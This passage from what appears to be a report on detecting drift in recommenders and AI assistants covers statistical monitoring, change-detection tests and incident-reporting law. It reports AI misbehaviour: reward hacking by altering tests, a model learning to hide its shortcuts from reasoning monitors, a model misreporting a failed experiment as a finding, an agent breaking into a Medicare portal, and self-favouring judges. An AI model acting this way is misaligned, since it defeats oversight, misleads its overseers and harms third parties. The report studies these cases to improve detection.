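| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US markets | 7% |
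| Shareholders | 3% |
| Lawyers for investors | 3% |

No group dominates, and auditors and the SEC, who have an official duty to find fraud, detected less than a fifth of the cases. Dyck and colleagues argue that employees and industry regulators do well because they come across the evidence during other work, while an investor's lawyer has to look for it. Several discoveries in the recommender cases also happened during other work. Wright found a problem while demonstrating the Brigham's software for another study, and the fishing crews made their discovery while fishing.

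Money also affects who reports fraud. Under a US law, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Federal programmes paid for some of the opioids that Practice Fusion's prompt encouraged, so an employee who exposed the scheme might have qualified for a reward. However, no whistleblower appears in the criminal filings.

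The consequences of speaking up may explain why. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. These figures probably understate the deterrent, because people who expected worse treatment would have kept quiet and so don't appear in the data.

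Auditors' share of the discoveries rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. A new standard had given auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, but it may not fully explain the increase, because they also had good reason to fear being the next to miss a fraud.

Fraud cases are an imperfect comparison for recommenders. Competitors exposed two of the cases in this report's table, or one if travel agents were first to notice the biased screens. In the fraud study, the listed groups made about 95% of the discoveries, leaving at most 5% for competitors and customers together. The difference makes sense because false accounts mainly hurt investors, while a biased ranking takes customers directly from a competitor. Journalists' share of the fraud cases rises to 24% if cases with larger penalties count for more, probably because a bigger scandal makes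 a better story. A faulty lead alert in one hospital's software would have given them little to report.

### Noticing, being believed and being able to act

Noticing a fault helps users only if the person who notices it can fix it or persuade someone who can. The pilot of the Rosco Poplar could order a turn himself, but the lookouts on the Royal Majesty depended on an officer who ignored their reports. A Coast Guard station also recorded the fishing crews' radio call, but according to the NTSB, the Coast Guard did not think the call would have alerted the station's operator either.

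Foundem understood what was wrong but had no power over Google's ranking, so it had to wait for the European Commission to rule. Dyck and colleagues' study of whistleblowers suggests that outsiders can also help by making other people's accusations more credible. Investors' lawyers rarely discover a fraud themselves, but their lawsuits may have this effect.

People who report a problem may be believed and still not know what to fix. Facebook's engineers needed months to find the cause of the surges they had noticed, and the Brigham's antiplatelet alert malfunctioned for 19 days despite early complaints. Wright and colleagues say that one of the four faults they describe, apparently the antiplatelet one, went unrecognised for several weeks. That is true only if recognition means that the technical teams understood the fault, rather than that a doctor had complained about it.

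Other people could have acted but didn't. OpenAI's managers released the April 2025 update despite their experts' doubts, and the pain prompt kept running after Purdue's lawyer considered pausing it.

Prosecutors are slow to notice problems, but they can force a company to act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Practice Fusion removed every alert that a drug company had paid for, including the pain prompt.

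### Drift that nobody has found

The table includes only drift that somebody eventually found, so it makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose 100 faults begin on the same day. Forty are obvious, and people find them all within a week. The other 60 are subtle, and each has a 10% chance of being found each year. After five years, people have found the 40 obvious faults and about 25 of the subtle ones (60 × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 25). The median lag among these 65 known faults is less than a week, but 35 faults are still undetected, and the median lag for all 100 is about 21 months.

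The table is also missing the shortest lags, because companies fix many faults within minutes and never mention them. This second bias works in the opposite direction from the first. Dyck and colleagues note that their own data omit both the frauds that nobody caught and the ones that companies stopped before the public heard of them.

Even known faults often go unpublished. When Wright and colleagues searched the medical literature for alert malfunctions like theirs, they found two reports, both more than 20 years old. Yet nearly all the hospital officers in their survey had seen at least one malfunction. The documented cases are therefore a small, unusual sample, probably skewed towards faults that caused a scandal, lawsuit or investigation, or that interested a researcher.

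A deliberate search, like the Oregon expert's review of five years of alert counts, can find some faults that ordinary detection misses. But the number found is only a minimum, because the expert would also have missed any fault that didn't visibly change the counts.

### What the collapse of an auditor revealed

Economists have the same difficulty with fraud, but the collapse of Enron's auditor helped them estimate how much of it stays hidden. In late 2001, Enron's accounts turned out to be false. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five biggest accounting firms and audited about a fifth of large US public companies. Andersen soon collapsed, and all its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short sellers also searched those companies for similar fraud.

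Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this burst of scrutiny. Their method starts from a basic rule of probability:

share of firms caught = share committing fraud × share of frauds caught

Only the left-hand side is visible. But suppose that fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies before the collapse, and that the extra scrutiny then exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. Dividing the equation for other companies by the one for Andersen's former clients cancels the unknown amount of fraud:

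normal detection rate = share caught at other firms / share caught at former Andersen clients

The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If, for example, investigators exposed old frauds at 6% of the former Andersen clients and 2% of the others, the normal detection rate would be one third.

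The estimated detection rate was 29% for securities fraud that auditors exposed, 34% for accounts that companies had to correct (excluding clerical errors), 47% for all securities fraud and 52% for cases that led to SEC enforcement. The researchers combined the first two measures, which cover what a new auditor is most likely to find. Their best estimate is that 33% of frauds are detected in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. They also estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

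The 33% detection rate assumes that scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. That assumption is surely too strong, and if some frauds stayed hidden, the true rate is even lower.

A more damaging objection would be that Andersen's clients were simply more dishonest. The researchers compared them with other companies on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of this. They repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, and found no statistically significant difference. The later comparison also bears on detection lags, because if the scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that were coming anyway, detected fraud at the other companies should have caught up in those years. There is little sign that it did.

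The evidence is weaker than the large sample suggests, because the estimate for auditor-exposed fraud is based on only 21 cases. The later comparison still gave a ratio of 0.63 for securities fraud of all kinds, where 1 would mean equal rates. With 53 cases, the difference could be due to chance, but it could also mean that Andersen's clients differed a little from other companies.

The one-third figure can't be applied to recommenders. Executives who commit fraud work to hide it from auditors, while a broken alert usually has no auditor and nobody is trying to conceal it.

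A similar experiment for recommenders would need an event that forces close scrutiny of some systems for reasons unrelated to how much they have drifted. Suppose a company that supplies alert software to hundreds of hospitals goes bankrupt after a bad investment, and its customers must retest every alert as they move to another supplier. If the retests find old faults in 12% of alerts, while other hospitals using ordinary methods find old faults in 3% of theirs over the same period, those methods catch at most about a quarter of the faults. The comparison would fail if the supplier had gone bankrupt because its alerts were bad, or if the two groups counted different things as faults.

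Wright's team did roughly half of this experiment when it reviewed all of the Brigham's active alerts, most of which nobody had suspected of malfunctioning. But the review had no comparison group.

AI assistants would be harder to study this way. A new auditor can examine a company's old accounts, but an earlier version of an assistant may be gone, so testers would need a preserved copy or a large store of its past answers. There are also only a few big assistants, and the collapse of one developer would lead to scrutiny of only one system. Researchers would have to compare smaller units, such as the thousands of businesses that build their own instructions and tools around an assistant, each of which can drift separately.

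## Signals that could reach users who do not check

Even if most people never check an assistant's answers, a few check some of them every day. Whether those checks reveal drift depends largely on what happens to the results.

### A thousand checks a day

Suppose an assistant gives 1 million answers a day and its users check 1,000 of them. If a check always exposes an error, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% increases the number of errors users find from an average of 50 a day to 60.

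Most people who find an error just work around it. If 5% of them report it, the ten extra errors add half a complaint a day. Meanwhile, the company already receives an average of 50 complaints a day, about everything from wrong answers to the price. If complaints arrive independently, the daily number has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. Over *T* days, the drift adds 0.5 × *T* complaints, while the standard deviation of the total grows to √(50 × *T*). The extra complaints amount to three standard deviations when

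0.5 × *T* = 3 × √(50 × *T*)

This gives 1,800 days, or almost five years.

A sentinel who collected the results of the same 1,000 checks would need about five days. The number of errors found has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 6.9 a day, and the drift adds ten errors a day:

10 × *T* = 3 × 6.9 × √*T*

Here *T* is about 4.3. Chance variation is nearly the same in both calculations, but the complaints include only a twentieth of the extra errors. The wait is inversely proportional to the square of that fraction, so it is about 400 times as long.

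Both calculations assume that errors are independent and that the baseline is known and stable. If one wrong answer typically reached ten checkers at once, the variance would be ten times as large and the sentinel would need about 43 days. A price increase that added one complaint a day would raise complaints by twice as much as the drift. Similarly, if students started asking harder questions before their exams, the sentinel's error rate could reach 6% without any change in the assistant.

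Rare faults need much larger samples. If a fault affects a fraction *f* of answers, the probability that *n* random samples all miss it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance that the fault appears at least once, the sentinel needs about

*n* = 3 / *f*

Detecting a fault in one answer in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 samples, or a month of checks at 1,000 a day. If planted memories changed 20 of the day's million answers, detecting the fault would take 150,000 samples. But if all 20 were among 2,000 answers about savings accounts, the fault would affect 1% of that group, and 300 samples from it would be enough. The sentinel would need a reason to look at savings accounts, which a single detailed complaint could provide. So complaints may be more useful for showing a sentinel where to look than for measuring the error rate.

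### Asking the same questions again

By asking the same questions every time, a sentinel can keep harder questions from distorting the baseline and reduce the effect of chance. If the old version of an assistant answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 940 of a different 1,000, the difference has a standard deviation of about 10, so a drop of 10 means little. With the same questions, the sentinel can ignore those on which both versions did equally well. If 15 answers went from right to wrong and five went from wrong to right, the net loss is still 10, but its standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5. The drop is then more than two standard deviations instead of about one, which is stronger evidence of a decline but not conclusive.

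A fixed set of test questions in which a user describes a personal quarrel and pushes back on the answer would probably have caught ChatGPT's sycophancy in March 2025, before the April update made it obvious. The set OpenAI used had no such questions. Fixed questions can find only the kinds of fault their writers thought to test for, and independent daily coding benchmarks have the same limit. The questions can also leak into a model's training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen them. Keeping them secret helps, but an auditor has to send them to the company's servers to use them.

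Other tests look for any change in the model, whether or not its answers are right. When asked for random numbers, language models pick some more often than others, and the pattern varies by model. Suppose a tester asks a model 200 times for a random number from 1 to 10, and it picks 7 in 120 replies. A month later, it picks 7 in only 90 of 200. The difference is about three standard deviations, so the model or its instructions have probably changed. The test costs almost nothing because each reply is one number.

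More sensitive tests use the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Some companies let customers see these probabilities. A small change in the model shifts them slightly even when the visible answer stays the same.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used this method on 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider. For more than four months, the researchers requested one token from every endpoint each hour and compared the latest 24 samples with the previous 24. They reported a change only if the difference exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and passed a fixed minimum.

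That threshold is very high because testing 189 endpoints every hour for four months produces about 540,000 comparisons. If the results followed a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations would have flagged more than 700 comparisons by chance.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints from seven of the ten providers. That is roughly one change per endpoint every 20 months, but a test this strict would have missed small changes. The researchers concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

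Many companies don't reveal their models' output probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test for ordinary customers with no inside access. The test assumes the model is unchanged unless there is enough evidence to reject that assumption, and it aims to limit false alarms, missed changes and cost. Possible changes include further training, a new system prompt, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computing power. In 2025, many Claude users suspected they were getting a cheaper version of this kind, and a test could have given them evidence for or against that.

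A relay is a company that sells access to other companies' models and passes customers' requests to them. Its customers have to trust the relay as well as the developer. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a low-cost test for relays.

A change test could have missed some of the faults in the Claude cases. In early August 2025, the routing bug affected 0.8% of requests to one model. If requests were independent, 24 hourly samples would have had only an 18% chance of including an affected request. In spring 2026, the faults were in Claude Code, not the API, so a tester using the API would have found nothing wrong.

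These tests also react to improvements. A sentinel can run one cheaply every hour and save the expensive set of questions for when the test detects a change. That would reveal a sudden update sooner, but it wouldn't help with a planted memory, which changes one user's account and not the model.

### Comparing one assistant with another

Asking two assistants the same question doesn't require any record of the past. When ChatGPT and Gemini repeated a journalist's made-up story about a hot-dog championship and Claude did not, the disagreement was reason enough to check the source. But disagreements are common even when nothing is wrong, since two good assistants may recommend different laptops, so the sentinel has to count them over many questions and look for a rise.

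The comparison works only if the second assistant doesn't make the same mistake, and assistants share a lot of training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. If each question has four options and both models pick a wrong one at random, they will agree a third of the time. The study found substantial correlation, which was stronger among more accurate models. Comparison may therefore become less useful as assistants improve, because they would share a larger proportion of their remaining errors.

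How much this matters depends on what caused the drift. A bug on one company's servers should not cause the same errors in a competitor's assistant, so comparing the two should reveal most of them. If two assistants read the same planted web page, their answers may agree because they share a source, as the Rosco Poplar's electronic charts did.

When two assistants disagree, companies increasingly use another model to decide which is right. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier evidence that models favour their own answers even after researchers control for quality. A model with this bias is likely to approve its own errors, so it is poorly suited to detecting them.

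Judging with a different model from the same developer may not solve the problem, because the bias extends to the answers of related models. Perhaps models give higher ratings to familiar text, or they rate a certain style highly and also write in it. The second explanation doesn't involve a preference for a model's own answers, but the ratings would be just as inflated.

An imperfect judge can still be useful if its error rates stay constant. Suppose it catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. When the error rate of the answers rises from 5% to 6%, the share it flags rises from 7.75% to 8.3%. With 1,000 answers a day, that increase reaches three standard deviations in about 21 days. This is slower than with a perfect judge but far faster than waiting for complaints. But if the judge accepts the new errors as readily as correct answers, the share it flags stays at 7.75%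 and doesn't reveal the drift.

Automated judges can also raise false alarms. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it expects of its employees. In one of these tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A sentinel model could likewise report a fault in its own test as drift. In a later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard. The models in the earlier round did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that called for judgment, so they are probably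 better suited to checking whether a program works than to judging whether advice about a divorce is sensible.

People can measure how good the judge is if they check a random sample of its decisions by hand. The sample needs to include answers the judge accepted, since flagged answers alone would reveal only its false alarms.

### Waiting for the outcome

The outcomes of some recommendations are better evidence of a fault than the recommendations themselves. A navigation company can compare how long each trip took with the time it predicted. Each screen of Practice Fusion's pain prompt looked reasonable, so the useful evidence was what doctors prescribed and how patients fared.

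Outcomes vary for many reasons, so the sentinel needs a similar group of people who didn't get the new version. A company can create this group by leaving randomly chosen users on the old version for a few months. If people return 10% of the products that the old version recommends and 11% of those that the new one recommends, the company needs about 17,000 purchases in each group for that difference to be three standard deviations. If customers have 30 days to return a product, a fault that starts today won't show up fully until next month.

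A bad pension recommendation may not cost the user anything for 20 years, and some outcomes never become visible, as when someone adopts a false belief and stays happy with it. OpenAI's test of its April 2025 update compared randomly chosen groups, but it measured approval and use, and flattery raised both. It should have measured something like whether people later regretted following the advice, though that data is harder to collect.

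The company that controls a recommender also chooses which outcome counts as success, and for Practice Fusion that was more prescriptions. Public agencies could sometimes measure outcomes on their own, since health insurers have prescription records and consumer regulators receive complaints about products. To link these outcomes to an assistant, the agencies would have to know who used it and which version each person had, which normally only the developer knows.

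### Searching pooled conversations

The developer also has the largest collection of evidence, because every conversation passes through its servers. A program can label each conversation by subject and by signs of trouble, remove names and other private details, and give staff only the totals. Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations used a model for the labelling. The developer can add a little random noise to each total so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in it. It can also hide any group with fewer than, say, 50 users.

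One study found severe distortions of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or 760 a day for a service with a million daily conversations. If an update raised the rate to 0.1%, the daily count would rise by 240. Random variation is only about 28 a day, so the increase would be obvious within a day even if every affected user was happy with the conversation. Monitoring pooled conversations could therefore have detected the problem that ChatGPT's approval ratings did not reveal in spring 2025.

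If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, it adds about 1,000 false cases a day. A new trend of writing horror stories could add another 240, making the total look the same as it would after a harmful update. Staff can tell the difference by having people read a small sample of flagged conversations, with the users' permission or under strict rules, although users lose some privacy.

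The privacy rules hide small problems. If a planted memory affects 20 people and the minimum group size is 50, staff won't see it. Removing company names from the summaries would also remove the clue that the system keeps recommending a particular bank. A false statement often looks like a true one in a transcript, so a program that reads only the conversation can't detect it.

Pooled monitoring also does not protect users from the company that runs it. If that company puts a sponsor's products first, it already knows why they sell and may have no interest in telling anyone else.

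### What misalignment adds

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. This can result from a bug in training or a planted memory, but the misalignment can also be present from release. Every method that relies on detecting a change then fails, because there is no earlier good version to compare with. The Brigham's alert-volume charts would also have missed an alert that was wrong from the start.

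A sentinel can sometimes replace the missing history with a pair of questions that should get the same answer. Suppose an assistant has always favoured its developer's products. The sentinel describes two products, gives one the developer's name and the other a competitor's, and asks which to buy. A second version of the question swaps the names but keeps the descriptions. The sentinel prepares 500 such questions and picks at random which version of each to ask. If the names don't matter, the assistant should choose the product with the developer's name about 250 times. Choosing it 290 times would be about 3.6 standard deviations above that. This test doesn't require knowing which product is better, because each description is equally likely to carry either name.

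This works for a bias that someone has already thought of. Misaligned behaviour may appear only in particular situations, such as when an assistant can act without approval or when its answer could affect whether it is replaced. If those situations make up one conversation in 10,000 and the assistant misbehaves in 1% of them, *f* is one in a million, and random sampling would take about 3 million conversations to find one example. A sentinel who invents such situations would need about 300. But a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so good results in invented situations are weaker evidence than the same results in real use.

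Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. The reasoning can reveal an intention that the answer leaves out. Developers often look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by altering the tests its code is supposed to pass.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes what can happen when training interferes with this signal. In a small training run of an unreleased model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

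| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model had mostly learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. These were small runs, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a model that people use.

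At the end of the run, the reasoning still mentioned almost two thirds of the hacks, so it remained informative. But anyone using it to estimate how often the model hacked would have needed to know how much the training had changed the reasoning. They could find out only by comparing it with something the penalty hadn't affected in the same way, such as the finished solutions.

A signal can lose some of its value even if nobody trains on it directly. Suppose a company makes 20 versions of a model, each with a true error rate of 5%. It tests each version on a different random set of 1,000 questions and releases the one with the best score. The scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will look, on average, about 1.3 points better than it is. When a sentinel later tests the released model on new questions, it may seem to have got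 worse even though it hasn't changed. The company can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose a model and another to monitor it.

### Getting the warning to users

When a sentinel finds a fault, users who don't check benefit only if the company repairs it or they hear about it some other way. The most direct way to tell them is a change notice. Anthropic displayed one when it lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026, but some users missed it and lost work. People who don't check answers probably don't read release notes either.

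Change notices are still useful to sentinels, who can rerun their tests when one appears. They could be more useful to users if companies sent them only to the people affected. In 2025, Anthropic could identify requests that had gone to the wrong servers. A company that had this information and the old conversations could reopen each affected conversation with a note that the answer may be wrong and a corrected version, even if the user hadn't suspected anything. This is harder when the fault is a slight bias, because the company may know that 1% of the answers were affected without knowing which ones.

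Incident reports go to people who can act when users can't, but they take time to arrive. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out a task on its own) was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government later released.

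| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at 2.42 am |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable |
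| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have heard about it |
| 24 September | The press reports the government's announcement |

The harm fell on somebody else's computer, so this wasn't drift as users of a recommender experience it, but the two lags still apply. OpenAI took up to 54 days to recognise the breach, then at least 29 more to tell Services Australia. The public heard at least 43 days after OpenAI knew. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company's response, and *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that he complained about the delay.

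OpenAI found the breach by searching stored records, and nobody at Services Australia had noticed it. Pooled monitoring can therefore reveal damage that the victim doesn't know about. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information, so the delay may have done little harm. But the agency couldn't fix the flaw in its portal until it knew the flaw existed.

Some of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI emailed the warning to an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. An agreed contact who reads such messages at any hour would have saved at least the first day and a half. Shortening the 29 days before the email would have required a change at OpenAI.

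An outside auditor can look for problems without waiting for the company to report them, but how much the auditor can find depends on what the company is required to show.

| Access | What an auditor could do | A case where it might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Repeat fixed questions and compare assistants | ChatGPT's March 2025 update |
| Earlier versions | Ask old and new versions the same questions | Claude Code's lower default effort |
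| Pooled usage data | Compare similar users and look for small changes | Facebook's faulty feed |
| Contracts and internal messages | Find out who asked for a change and why | Practice Fusion's pain prompt |

An auditor who has only the public product can't be sure that it behaves the same way for everyone, and one whom the company chooses and pays may be reluctant to find fault. An employee who already knows about the problem may expose it sooner. OpenAI's tone team reportedly recognised the sycophancy before the April 2025 release, and several Practice Fusion employees had doubts about the pain prompt. But telling outsiders is a large risk for employees, as whistleblowers in Dyck and colleagues' fraud study found. Legal protection reduces that risk if it covers the kind of problem they have noticed.

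### What the law requires

The EU and California already require developers to report some of this information, mostly about serious harm and mostly to regulators. The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements for general-purpose models on developers whose models pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must test these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it.

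The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines, with extra rules for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its term for their ranking software, "recommender systems", is narrower than "recommender" in this report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest AI models, with more duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

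| | EU AI Act | Digital Services Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must tell the public | That they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | The main factors in a ranking | Its safety framework, and a report on each new or substantially changed model |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents, to regulators | No general duty to report a faulty ranking | Critical safety incidents, to the state, within 15 days |
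| Outside scrutiny | Regulators can evaluate the largest models | Yearly independent audits of the largest services, and data for approved researchers | No compulsory independent audit |
| Insiders | EU whistleblower rules cover breaches of the Act | No separate protection in the Act | Protection for staff who handle the most serious risks |

The definitions leave out most of the drift in the earlier cases. A serious incident under the AI Act involves death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. SB 53 is narrower, and its critical safety incidents mainly cause death or injury or involve a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls outside a test,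 in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An assistant that became somewhat worse at coding would meet neither definition. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't have either, as it injured nobody and apparently exposed no personal data.

Flattery is a harder case for incident reporting. If an assistant's encouragement contributed to someone's death, the AI Act's definition of a serious incident could apply, but the company would first have to connect the death to the model. A rise in mild sycophancy across millions of conversations would do harm that no single incident report would describe.

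The AI Act also bans AI systems that use deceptive or manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban might cover an assistant with secret instructions to sell opioids, but probably not one that secretly promoted a slightly worse book. It is also of little use until someone discovers the instructions.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to covering ordinary drift in a ranking. The largest services must let people choose a ranking that doesn't depend on a profile of them, which users can compare, to a limited extent, with their usual feed. Platforms must also describe their main ranking factors in their terms and tell users about significant changes to those terms. But in Facebook's 2021 fault, the software stopped applying a stated factor without any change to the stated factors themselves, and a company can't announce a change it doesn't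 know about. Annual audits could also miss a fault that began and ended between them. The Act applies to an AI assistant only if it counts as a search engine or platform, or is part of one.

SB 53's reports on changed models have a similar gap. Programmers lost days of work when Claude Code declined in spring 2026, but all three causes were in settings, instructions or surrounding software. A developer could reasonably say that none of them substantially changed the model.

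The insider protections depend on the same definitions. Under California's SB 53, an employee whose job is to manage catastrophic risks can report one to the authorities, and large developers must also give such employees an anonymous way to report internally. An employee who thinks a new version flatters people too much may have no protection under this law, even if they are right. The EU rules are broader because they cover any breach of the AI Act, but an assistant can serve its users badly without breaching it.

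None of the three laws gives users a general right to be told that an assistant was faulty when it answered them. American carmakers, by comparison, must write to the owners of cars with a safety defect, whether or not those owners have checked for one.
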